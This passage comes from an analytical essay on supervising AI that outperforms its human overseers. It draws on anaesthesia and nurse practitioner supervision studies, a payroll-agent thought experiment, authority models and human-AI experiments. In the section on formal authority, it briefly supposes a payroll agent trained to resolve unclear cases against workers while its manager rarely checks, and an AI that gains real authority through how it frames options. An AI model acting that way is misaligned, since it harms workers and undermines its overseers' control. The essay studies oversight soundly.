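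Dulisse and Cromwell used the early opt-outs to test whether supervision mattered. They analysed 481,440 hospital stays for surgery, drawn from a 5% sample of Medicare patients from 1999 to 2005, by which time 14 states had dropped the requirement. They measured deaths in hospital and seven indicators of complications, such as respiratory failure after an operation, and adjusted for the patient's age, sex and race and the difficulty of the procedure. Neither deaths nor complications rose after states opted out, and they recommended that Medicare drop the supervision requirement everywhere.

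That is what we'd expect if the surgeon's supervision was only nominal, but it is also what we'd expect if the rule change had little effect on practice. Dulisse and Cromwell explain that opting out could affect patients only if it changed who gave the anaesthetics, and if that change affected outcomes. They found little sign of the first. Their figures for the share of surgical anaesthetics under each arrangement were:

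| Arrangement | Opt-out states, 1999 | Opt-out states, 2005 | Other states, 1999 | Other states, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse anaesthetist, no anaesthesiologist | 17.6% | 22.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Anaesthesiologist, no nurse anaesthetist | 40.7% | 42.8% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Both together | 41.7% | 34.7% | 45.8% | 46.5% |

The share of cases without an anaesthesiologist rose by about five percentage points in both groups of states, so the opt-out probably wasn't the main reason. *Provider turf wars and Medicare payment rules* (Munnich, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also found a small response. After nurse anaesthetists gained independence, anaesthesiologists' billing for supervising them fell by only 3%, and there was no evidence that hospitals used more nurse anaesthetists.

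A narrower comparison comes closer to isolating the surgeon's contribution. Before a state opted out, a nurse anaesthetist working without an anaesthesiologist was supposed to have another physician, usually the surgeon, as supervisor. Afterwards, the hospital could drop that arrangement. In these cases the odds of death were 0.65 times those of a reference group before the opt-out and 0.69 times afterwards, and the difference was not statistically significant. (The reference group was patients of anaesthesiologists working alone in the other states.)

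But only 26,876 of the hospital stays came after an opt-out, and perhaps 6,000 of these involved a nurse anaesthetist without an anaesthesiologist. At the death rates in the study, that means about 130 deaths. By a rough calculation, these numbers are consistent with anything from a 15% fall in the odds of death to a 30% rise. The patient's illness or the surgery also probably caused most of these deaths. Around 2% of the patients died in hospital from any cause, while serious harm from anaesthesia is rare whoever gives it. A good supervisor could therefore prevent half of all anaesthetic deaths with hardly any visible effect on total deaths.

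The billing records don't show who was supervising, either. Dulisse and Cromwell generally counted a nurse as working solo if there was a claim from the nurse and none from an anaesthesiologist. AAPC's *Anesthesia Coding Alert* recommends the billing code QZ, which stands for a service without medical direction by a physician, for a centre where the physicians performing endoscopies also supervise the nurse anaesthetists. The data can therefore look the same whether the operating physician watches the nurse closely or nobody does.

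Some "solo" nurses may have had help from an anaesthesiologist. *Anesthesiologists are affiliated with many hospitals* found that, of 538 hospitals that used only the QZ code in a sample of 2013 Medicare claims, 47.5% had affiliated anaesthesiologists. Affiliation doesn't prove that an anaesthesiologist took part in any given operation, but it makes the code an unreliable sign that none did. Hospitals in opt-out states could also still require a surgeon to supervise, since the opt-out removed only a federal condition.

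Beck (2026), an anaesthesiologist, argues in *Opt-out states and physician-led anesthesia care explained* that an opt-out changes nothing unless the state also amends its own laws, and that nearly all states' laws require some form of physician involvement. AANA, the nurse anesthetists' association, counts 44 states whose nursing laws and nursing-board rules don't require supervision. Both could be right, because some states require "collaboration" or "direction" instead, and a requirement may also appear outside the nursing laws and rules.

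The nurse anaesthetists' association paid for the study by Dulisse and Cromwell, who took sole responsibility for the analysis and conclusions. Becker's ASC Review's *ASA President Offers 6 Observations on Study of CRNAs as Sole Provider* lists six objections to the study from the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). The first, that the billing data are weak, is sound, but the ASA has as much at stake as the nurses do. Jay Horowitz, a nurse anaesthetist quoted in AORN's *Are Anesthesia Opt-Outs Worth It?*, accuses both associations of trading "paid-for science".

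The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *MFTM Research Summary February 2021 Update* (2021) cites an analysis of 194,430 operations on Medicare patients in Pennsylvania from 1991 to 1994. The odds of death were 8% higher among patients whose anaesthesia was not provided by a physician anaesthesiologist. The analysis concerns the value of an anaesthesiologist, who is an expert in the work, whereas the opt-out also frees nurses from supervision by surgeons, who aren't. It therefore contradicts the opt-out result less directly than it seems to. Patients might lose nothing when a surgeon stops supervising and still be safer with an anaesthesiologist present.

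It is hard to establish whether they are safer, because anaesthesiologists and nurses treat different patients. In the Medicare data, anaesthesiologists working alone had harder procedures on average, and the records lacked the standard score for how ill a patient was before surgery. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a narrative review, calls the research on autonomous nurse anaesthetists contradictory and the true effect almost impossible to ascertain. AANA cites a later study by Negrusa and colleagues whose title reports "no measurable impact" of wider practice rights on complications. But if wider rights seldom change what happens in the operating theatre, we would also learn little about supervision from that result.

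### Agreements with nurse practitioners

The surgeon is in the same room as the nurse, but a physician who oversees a nurse practitioner (a nurse with postgraduate training who can diagnose and treat patients) may work in another town. Many American states require the two to have a written agreement. Some agreements require little more than that the physician be reachable by telephone and occasionally review a sample of charts.

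Physicians usually have longer training than the nurse practitioners they supervise, so the nurse practitioner isn't always the more competent one. But a nurse practitioner who has treated diabetes for 15 years may well know more about it than a physician who last adjusted an insulin dose as a resident. Chart review is weak supervision even when the physician knows more. If she reads 10 of the 300 charts that a nurse practitioner completes each month, she has a one-in-thirty chance of seeing the one that contains a dangerous error. The chart also won't mention a lump in a patient's neck if the nurse practitioner never felt it.

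Contact between nurse practitioners and physicians varies a great deal. In *Views and experiences of nurse practitioners and medical practitioners with collaborative practice*, Schadewaldt, McInnes and colleagues (2013) reviewed 27 studies from seven countries and noted that collaboration often consists only of referrals and occasional consultations. They also cite a finding that a nurse practitioner in primary care works with 4.4 physicians on average, most of them on the same site. Whatever the agreement requires, a nurse practitioner who can ask a colleague down the corridor may get more help in a week than from a year of chart review.

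In one of the reviewed studies, 16% of the 79 patients who saw a nurse practitioner went on to a physician for follow-up. This roughly indicates how often nurse practitioners sought help, but not how often physicians looked at a case without being asked. Both professions valued nurse practitioners who recognised their own limits, so much depends on their deciding when to call, as residents also must. The most often reported barrier to collaboration was that physicians didn't know what nurse practitioners were trained and permitted to do, and without knowing this, a physician can't tell when a nurse practitioner has exceeded those limits.

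In *The shifting meaning of supervision in modern health care*, Lesaca (2026), a Pittsburgh psychiatrist who has signed many such agreements, writes that "availability substitutes for presence" and that documentation replaces engagement. This is one doctor's opinion, though it fits the pattern of occasional consultations. Lesaca also observes that many nurse practitioners keep a relationship with a physician even in states that let them practise alone, usually to share risk rather than to get oversight.

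If that is common, comparing states with and without compulsory agreements will reveal little about the value of supervision. A state could abolish the agreements while nurse practitioners kept consulting the same physicians, or keep them while the two hardly ever spoke. Neither Schadewaldt and colleagues nor Lesaca measured what happened to patients after a state abolished its requirement. AHRQ PSNet's *No harm found when nurse anesthetists work without supervision by physicians* (2015) mentions studies in other settings in which non-physician clinicians provided care of equivalent quality. Those results are evidence of the clinicians' skill, but they don't isolate what an agreement adds to it. To measure that, researchers would have to record how often the physician and the nurse practitioner discussed a case and whether the discussion changed the treatment.

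### Who had already judged these clinicians

The opt-out studies are the best evidence here that a supervisor who adds little can step back without visible harm, but they are not strong evidence. When a state removes the surgeon's supervision, it also leaves other checks on nurse anaesthetists in place. They have trained under people who know anaesthesia and passed a certification examination, and the hospital still has to decide what they may do there.

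Beck describes a 2024 inspection of a hospital in Modesto, California, an opt-out state. The inspectors found that unsafe practice by nurse anaesthetists had seriously harmed one patient and could have seriously harmed three more. They also found that the hospital had let the nurses prescribe and treat patients beyond what their licences allowed, and had not followed its own rules for checking their credentials. AANA (2024), apparently responding to publicity about this case, called the anaesthesiologists' reports erroneous and noted that an investigation was pending. One hospital can't show how common such failures are. But if the inspectors were right, part of the fault lay in how the hospital had decided what its nurses could do, which a surgeon busy operating was poorly placed to correct.

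These supervisors also worked among people who knew enough to judge the work they couldn't judge themselves. A radiology department could repeat the resident's scan, an anaesthesiologist could review the nurse's records, and a diabetes specialist could see the nurse practitioner's patient. Someone with that knowledge had usually assessed the clinician's work before the clinician began to practise with so little supervision.

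An AI system that is better at a task than every available expert has no such examiner. The payroll manager has an easier problem, because a programmer could read the code that she can't. If her company had a programmer test the agent thoroughly on overtime calculations before she started using it, her approval might add little, and removing it might do little harm. If nobody tested it, the agent is more like a nurse anaesthetist who never took the examination, and the manager's approval is the only check on its work.

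## Why would a reasonable supervisor approve almost everything?

Suppose the payroll manager's company has tested its agent, and she now supervises simpler work. The agent decides whether each shift counts as overtime. The manager has the rota and the pay rules, so she can form her own opinion before she approves or changes the agent's answer. The agent is right 95% of the time and she is right 80% of the time. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to misjudge a shift the agent gets wrong than one it gets right.

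Out of 1,000 shifts, the agent and the supervisor are both right on 760 and both wrong on 10. Only the agent is right on 190, and only the supervisor is right on 40. They therefore disagree on 230 shifts (23%), and the agent is right on 190 of those (83%).

If the manager overrides the agent whenever they disagree, the final answer is always hers, and accuracy falls from the agent's 95% to her 80%. Over 1,000 shifts, she corrects 40 errors and introduces 190. Overriding a random half of the disagreements would still lower accuracy to 87.5%. She therefore does best to approve everything, even if she has studied each shift for ten minutes, and her approval record will be identical to that of a manager who never opened the rota.

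Even if a manager's colleague also disagrees with the agent, the agent is still slightly more likely to be right (54%), assuming each manager is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Overriding the agent becomes the better choice only when three such managers all disagree with it.

### Doubt as a reason to refer a case

Approving everything wastes what the manager knows. She disagrees with the agent on 230 shifts, which include 40 of its 50 errors. The agent is wrong on 17% of the shifts where she disagrees and only 1.3% of those where she agrees. The agent is usually right even when she disagrees, but her disagreement is a good reason to send the case to someone else. If she refers all 230 to a specialist in employment law who always gets them right, accuracy rises to 99%. Referring them is better than accepting the agent's answers as long as the specialist is right on more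 than 83% of them.

Many descriptions of oversight give the supervisor no way to express doubt. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, describes a human oversight policy as a function with two possible outputs, accept and reject. Its inputs include expertise that the machine may lack. A doubtful manager who has to choose between those two outputs will reasonably accept, without anyone hearing of her doubt.

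Breast screening has a third option, called arbitration. Two readers examine each mammogram, and if they disagree, a further reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of such cases at one unit. Of 815 women with conflicting readings, the unit recalled 312 and found cancer in 40. Treating every disagreement as an all-clear would have missed those 40 cancers at that screening, and recalling all 815 women would have sent 503 more for further tests.

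Referral works only if the arbitrator is good enough. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 50,000 women at two British centres, with an AI tool in place of the second reader. After 22 readers had arbitrated 8,732 cases, the results were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators removed false alarms that the AI had raised, but they also wrongly overruled it on some women whose cancers were found before or at the next screening.

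Arbitration also takes time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing one reader with AI raised arbitration readings by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by 32%, because the AI did many of the initial readings.

### When both make the same mistake

Assuming that the agent and the manager make errors independently is generous, because both will get the wrong answer if someone mistyped the end of a shift in the rota. The table keeps their accuracies at 95% and 80% and changes only how often they are wrong together.

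| Both wrong, per 1,000 shifts | Disagreements | Agent right when they disagree | Agent's errors found among the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 (independent errors) | 230 | 83% | 80% |
| 30 | 190 | 89% | 40% |
| 50 | 150 | 100% | 0% |

In every row, there are 150 more shifts where only the agent is right than where only the manager is. Overriding the agent at every disagreement therefore lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, however their errors overlap. The value of referring disagreements to a specialist does depend on the overlap. In the last row, the manager is wrong whenever the agent is, so a specialist who sees only the disagreements never sees any of the agent's errors.

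McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured how often two programs that rate the severity of suspicious network traffic were wrong on the same records. Each was wrong on a little under 20% of 82,332 records. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of records, but both were wrong on 13.4%. The two programs agreed in 57% of the cases where the combined system was wrong, so a rule that calls in a human only when they disagree would have missed those errors. Strengthening one program made it slightly more accurate, but the two then disagreed less often and their errors overlapped more. These were small shifts in one system, though the same pattern appeared in a second dataset, on hospital readmissions.

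Large language models, too, often give the same wrong answer, and the more accurate ones do so more, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

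The overlap in errors isn't always so large. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an AI judge called JEV passes a case to a stronger model when its confidence is low. On one test, JEV made 75 errors, and GPT-6 made only 15 of the same ones. GPT-6 could have corrected the other 80%, the same share as in the example with independent errors.

All of these comparisons are between machines, and a person may well make different errors from an AI. But the manager can lose that advantage by reading the agent's answer first. *JEV-as-a-Judge* notes that a second judge who sees the first one's verdict has more information, but its errors then depend on the first judge's. If the company wants to use her doubt as a warning, she should write down her own answer before she sees the agent's.

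### Unequal costs and private knowledge

So far, all errors have counted equally and referrals have had no downside. Suppose again that the errors are independent and the specialist is always right. Referring the 230 disagreements catches 40 errors, or one for about every six referrals, so it is worthwhile if an uncorrected error is more than about six times as bad as a referral. Referring the other 770 shifts would catch only 10 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if an uncorrected error is more than 77 times as bad as a referral.

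Between those two points, the manager should refer the disagreements and approve the rest. Suppose an error costs 20 times as much as a referral. Approving everything or referring everything would cost as much as 1,000 referrals, while referring only the disagreements would cost as much as 430. A supervisor who is much less accurate than the agent can therefore save the company more than half of the cost without overriding any answers.

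If there is no specialist to ask, a supervisor can be justified in overriding in one direction when one kind of error is much worse than the other. The manager's company would rather overpay a little than end up in a dispute. Suppose half of the shifts really are overtime, and that she and the agent are each as accurate on overtime shifts as on other shifts. When the agent says no and she says yes, there is a 17% chance that the worker is owed the money. She should pay if wrongly withholding overtime is more than about five times as bad as wrongly paying it, even though she is probably mistaken. When the agent says yes and she says no, she should approve the agent's answer.

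McDonnell and colleagues' system follows a similar rule, taking the more severe rating when its two programs disagree. With this rule and an extra flag for doubtful all-clears, the system underrated the severity of 1.7% of all records, including harmless traffic, compared with 4.8% when it averaged the two programs' probabilities. Exact accuracy fell from 80.8% to 73.6%, and the 1.7% assumes that human analysts resolve every flagged case correctly. That may still be a good trade for someone guarding a network against rare attacks.

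The manager can also know something the agent doesn't. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 shifts fall under the warehouse's Sunday agreement. The agent has never seen the agreement and gets half of these shifts wrong, while the manager gets them all right. If she decides those 40 and approves everything else, accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, which neither could reach alone.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with the help of an AI that was given only the image. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history as well improved their diagnoses. But they tended to treat their own reading and the AI's prediction as independent evidence, though both came from the same X-ray.

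Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model that mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A doctor who doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes a test result into account may count the result twice. In their model, AI advice helps only if the benefit of its new information outweighs the harm from double counting. When the doctor and the AI know largely the same things, it is best to rely on only one of them. So before overriding the agent, the payroll manager should ask whether she has information it lacks, because disagreement alone is weak evidence that it is wrong.

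Feeling sure is a weaker reason to override the agent than having separate information. Suppose she is right on 99% of the shifts where she feels certain. If the agent disagrees on one of these, and their errors are independent, her chance of being right drops to 84%. Overriding is still the better choice, but she should be less confident than she feels, and less confident still if she and the agent tend to err on the same shifts.

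*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers a fixed rule that turns several parties' probabilities into a decision. Each party is calibrated, meaning that when it says 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. The paper proves that unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse in some situations than the least accurate party would alone. The exception is when another party is completely certain, because a calibrated party that is certain is never wrong. This supports a division of labour in which the AI decides and the supervisor overrides only obvious errors. A company can do better if it knows that the errors are independent, or has data on who tends to be right when the two disagree.

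### Formal and real authority

In the overtime example the manager forms an opinion on every shift at no cost. In most jobs she would have to decide how much effort to put into forming one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this decision for bosses and their subordinates. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A supervisor and a subordinate, whom economists call the agent, choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one would do serious harm. The model uses these quantities:

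- *B* is the supervisor's profit from the project that is best for her.
- *α*, the congruence of interests, is the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the project the agent likes best. It lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the agent's favourite is as good for her as her own.
- *e* is the probability that the agent finds out what each project would bring.
- *E* is the probability that the supervisor finds out.
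- *g*(*E*) is what it costs her, in time and effort, to reach that probability. Each further step costs more than the last.

If the supervisor is informed, she picks her own favourite and gets *B*. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal and expects *αB*, because choosing blindly could land her with a harmful project. If neither is informed, they do nothing and she gets zero. Her expected payoff is therefore

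*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

She should keep investigating until one more unit of *E* costs as much as it brings. Setting the derivative with respect to *E* to zero gives

(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*′(*E*).

The left side is the value to the supervisor of informing herself, which is the *B* she gets if she knows minus the *αeB* she would expect if she didn't. This value shrinks as the agent improves. With *α* at 0.9, it is 0.55*B* when the agent is informed half of the time, but only 0.145*B* when he is informed 95% of the time. It is therefore rational for her to investigate less and approve more proposals unread, so real authority passes to the agent even though she can still overrule him. The value never falls to zero while their interests differ. Even if the agent is always informed, it is (1 − *α*)*B*, or 0.1*B* here.

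This version assumes that the supervisor and agent investigate at the same time, but a sign-off usually comes after the work. Aghion and Tirole also consider a supervisor who starts investigating only after she receives a proposal. In their model, an agent proposes something only if he is informed, so *e* drops out and the value of checking a proposal is (1 − *α*)*B* however skilled he is. A more skilled agent therefore gives her more proposals to check, and she has as much reason to check each one as she would if he were less skilled.

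That result holds only if the agent admits when it doesn't know, and the payroll agent may well give confident answers when it is guessing. In that case, checking its answers also protects the manager against bad guesses. The agent makes fewer bad guesses as it improves, so her reason to check weakens again.

Supervisors in the model also approve more when they are overloaded or in a hurry. Someone responsible for many agents finds each extra minute of attention more expensive, and a short deadline leaves time for only a cursory look. Aghion and Tirole think some of this inattention is useful, because people put less effort into proposals if they expect the boss to overrule them. An AI that works equally hard either way gives the supervisor no such reason to look away. (What the supervisor's own effort costs, and whether pay can make up for it, is a separate problem.)

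*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that chooses which options to show managers, and how to describe the trade-offs, can gain real authority even if the managers keep the formal sign-off. Formal authority is still of some use to an uninformed supervisor, though. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can refuse to approve any project until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that it isn't one of the harmful ones.

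All of this assumes that the manager knows *α*. Suppose the payroll agent's vendor trained it to keep wage bills low, so it resolves unclear cases against the worker. The agent is informed 95% of the time, and the manager believes *α* is 0.95 when it is 0.6. She thinks informing herself is worth about 0.10*B*, but it is worth 0.43*B*, so she checks far too little. Each approval brings her 0.6*B* on average instead of the 0.95*B* she expects. Since she rarely investigates, she rarely sees the cases that would correct her belief. If *α* were negative, she would do better to reject every proposal than to approve them all unread.

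Overestimating the agent's skill has a similar effect, because *α* and *e* enter the first formula only as a product. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study a worker who spreads limited effort over many projects. If she overrates the AI, she withdraws too much effort from each project, and over some range a more capable AI makes their joint results worse. If she underrates it, a more capable AI still improves the results, but more slowly.

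### Why she may never learn which of them is better

The manager was reasonable to defer because she knew the agent was right 95% of the time and she was right 80% of the time. A supervisor usually has to learn such figures on the job, and de Véricourt and Gurkan prove in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* that she may never learn them.

In one example, a doctor decides whether patients need a biopsy. A machine advises her, and she doesn't know whether it is better or worse than she is. For each patient, she combines its recommendation with her own judgment, giving the recommendation more weight the more she trusts the machine. If she orders the biopsy, the result shows whether the machine was right, and she revises her belief about it. Otherwise, she learns nothing about the machine from that patient.

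Once she trusts the machine enough, she orders a biopsy only when it recommends one. She then sees the cancers it catches and its false alarms, but not the cancers it misses or the healthy patients it rightly leaves alone. Suppose one patient in ten is sick, and a better machine correctly classifies 95% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones, while a worse machine correctly classifies 70% of each.

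If the machine is the better one, then among 1,000 patients it finds 95 of the 100 cancers and raises 45 false alarms. Each cancer it finds is weak evidence in its favour, because a worse machine would also find most cancers. But each false alarm is strong evidence against it, because a worse machine raises six times as many. The 45 false alarms outweigh the 95 successes, so she stops trusting the machine and goes back to her own judgment. She then orders biopsies that it advises against, discovers that it was usually right, and starts to trust it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that her belief in a better machine swings like this forever when few enough cases need action, which with these numbers means that fewer than about 24% of patients are sick.

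The opposite failure can occur when most cases need action. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are sick and the machine is the worse one. While the doctor follows it, she sees 560 successes and 60 false alarms, and the 240 sick patients it wrongly clears never get a biopsy. She may settle permanently on the belief that the machine is better, though enough early failures can lead her to the correct belief instead.

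These results depend on the doctor learning only from the patients she acts on. In the first example, a better machine would recommend about 140 biopsies per 1,000 patients and a worse one 340. A doctor who knew roughly how common the disease was could tell them apart by counting the recommendations, but the doctor in the model doesn't count them. Real doctors may do somewhat better, though probably few keep such a tally.

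*Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, concludes that people who keep overruling a machine don't necessarily have an inherent mistrust of machines. Similarly, people who keep approving a machine's decisions may not have an inherent trust in machines. The payroll manager hears about errors mainly when workers complain, and they complain about missing overtime far more often than about being overpaid. If the agent mostly errs by overpaying, she could approve its work for years and think it nearly perfect.

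*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) calls the underlying difficulty the selective labels problem, meaning that people's decisions determine which outcomes they see. It recommends randomly choosing which cases come with AI advice, so that researchers can compare decisions made with and without it. More simply, the manager could write down her own answers for 100 randomly chosen shifts and have the specialist check both her answers and the agent's, including those on which they agree. If the agent made about 5 errors and she made about 20, she would see which of them was better. But if they were right 99% and 98% of the time, 100 shifts would be far too few to tell.

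## What do experiments show when people review the work of a more capable AI?

In theory, the payroll manager does best to approve nearly all of her agent's answers and refer the ones she doubts to a specialist. In experiments, reviewers accept wrong work and introduce errors into correct work by changing it.

How much each failure matters depends on how good the work was to begin with. Suppose an AI makes 100 diagnoses, 80 of them right, and a physician finds and fixes half of the 20 errors. She improves the results as long as she spoils fewer than 10 of the 80 right diagnoses, or 12.5%. If the AI gets 95 right, she fixes 2.5 errors on average and can afford to spoil only 2.6% of the right diagnoses. In general, if the work is right with probability *p* and the reviewer fixes a share *d* of the errors, she does more good than harm only if the share of right answers she spoils is below

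*d*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

A reviewer whose habits never change can therefore go from useful to harmful as the AI improves.

Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as one aim of oversight and synergy as a more demanding one. Synergy means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Researchers can test error detection by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. To test for synergy, they also need to know how good the work was before anyone changed it.

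### The same supervisors for an AI and for people

Google ran the most direct comparison. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the same pool of physicians supervised an AI system, early-career physicians, and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Physician assistants also diagnose and treat patients, usually under some physician supervision. The AI, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients by text but leaves all individual advice to a supervisor. The human groups worked under the same restriction.

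Actors played the patients in 60 written scenarios. Each actor performed a scenario three times, once with the AI and once with a member of each human group. After each interview, the AI or the clinician wrote up the case, proposed a diagnosis and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. One of 20 supervising physicians then read the note beside the full transcript, edited it as needed, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Another 19 physicians rated both the original and the edited notes.

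The supervisors had a median of 12 years' experience and had supervised colleagues before. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the patient, but did not tell them whether the AI or a clinician had conducted the interview. A general distrust of machines is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although the supervisors may have recognized the AI's notes because they were much longer than the clinicians'.

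The AI's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Another AI graded each diagnosis by comparing it with the condition in the script. Vedadi and colleagues report these figures for the supervised consultations, so the edits may have affected them. But the physician raters also preferred the AI's notes before anyone had edited them.

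The supervisors' edits improved the diagnostic quality of the AI's work in 4 of 60 scenarios (6.7%) and reduced it in 13 (21.7%). Their edits improved 12 cases for the early-career physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and tended to help both groups overall.

It is less certain that supervision harmed the AI's diagnoses. By a rough calculation, if edits were as likely to help as to hurt, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in 20. Vedadi and colleagues also mention regression towards the mean. A very high rating usually reflects some luck with the rater, so the edited note will tend to be rated lower even if the edit was harmless. The same effect would make edits to the weaker human notes look better than they were.

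Supervisors also had fewer mistakes to correct when they reviewed the AI's work. The AI's first choice was wrong in 11 scenarios, compared with 28 for the early-career physicians and 22 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Dividing the number of improved cases by these numbers gives 36%, 43% and 45%. The counts are small and the ratios combine two different measures, so they are only suggestive. But they fit the explanation that supervisors were about as good at correcting the AI's poor diagnoses as other people's, and that the AI gave them fewer poor diagnoses to correct and more good ones that they could make worse.

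Supervisors accepted the AI's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They accepted the same number from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose first diagnosis was right in 11 fewer cases than the AI's, so approval rates did not reflect the difference in accuracy. The raters considered the supervisor's decision on the AI's cases appropriate only half of the time. In 43.3% of cases, they thought the supervisor had not edited the message appropriately.

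The supervisors did help with some errors. They consistently corrected confabulations, meaning details the interview didn't support. In one case, the AI had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A supervisor can find such a mistake by reading the transcript, even if she is the weaker diagnostician. Edits also tended to improve the AI's recommendations for follow-up, but they worsened its choice of tests, which had been one of its strengths.

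We don't know that the AI was more competent than its supervisors, because the supervisors never diagnosed the cases on their own. It clearly did better than the early-career physicians, but the supervisors had more than twice their experience. The format also suited the AI. Clinicians rarely interview patients by text, and physicians especially are not used to taking a history without giving advice. None of the clinicians in the study had special training for the task, and they couldn't physically examine a scripted patient.

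The supervisors and the raters may also have disagreed about what makes a good note. Supervisors often edited with billing or later readers in mind, and a rater thinking only of the diagnosis might see no benefit in those edits. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and according to the paper, all of its authors are Alphabet employees. These ties are a reason to be careful about the AI's lead over the clinicians. They are less of a reason to doubt the result on edits, because that result weakens the paper's own case for having physicians supervise the AI.

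Reviewing one of the AI's cases took a physician about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a later Google test of AMIE with real patients who had urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic. A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The study was designed to test whether using AMIE this way was practical and safe, rather than to measure how much the physician added.

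### Does a person add anything to a stronger AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used systems older than today's chatbots. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

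The analysis expresses differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When the person was stronger, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54, which would place an average combined result at about the 29th percentile of results from the AI alone.

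One of the experiments used the same interface, and an AI that was right 73% of the time, for three different tasks. On one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. On another, identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If that is right, a supervisor has less to add as the AI overtakes her, and she is also worse at judging when to trust it.

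This analysis compares results against whichever party scored higher in each experiment, which makes the baseline slightly too demanding because the higher score is partly luck. The results also varied widely between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, points out that the overall effect disappeared in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. But that effect is an average across all tasks, so its disappearance doesn't show that people had stopped lowering the performance of the stronger systems.

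The same team has repeated the exercise for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed errors the agents made.

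Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether the people improved on what the AI would have done alone. People and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

In most of these experiments, the AI advised a person who was doing the task, whereas a supervisor approves work the AI has already done. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) helps to connect the two situations because it recorded participants' answers to difficult written cases before and after they saw the AI's answers. Nearly all of the 97 participants were doctors, and three quarters worked in nephrology.

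In this experiment, GPT-5 was more competent than the doctors who judged its answers. Its top three diagnoses included the right one in 77.1% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors working without AI. Doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions improved from 25.4% to 57.5%, still about 20 percentage points below GPT-5 alone.

The doctors fell short mainly because they kept their own wrong answers. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. After seeing GPT-5's suggestion, the doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. If their job had been to sign off GPT-5's diagnoses rather than take its advice, the same choices would have replaced 93 right answers with wrong ones.

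Doctors made the opposite mistake only once, changing a right answer to a wrong one after an incorrect suggestion. Bentegeac and colleagues put this at 1 in 69, but the 69 appear to be all of the group's initially right answers, including those where GPT-5 agreed. The risk from an incorrect suggestion was therefore higher than 1 in 69, though one case is too few to say by how much.

It is reasonable for a doctor to keep her first opinion if she believes she is better at diagnosis than GPT-5, and with real patients she may be. The written cases gave all the relevant facts in order and concerned a single diagnosis, whereas a doctor on a ward has to work out which facts matter, so GPT-5's lead might be smaller there.

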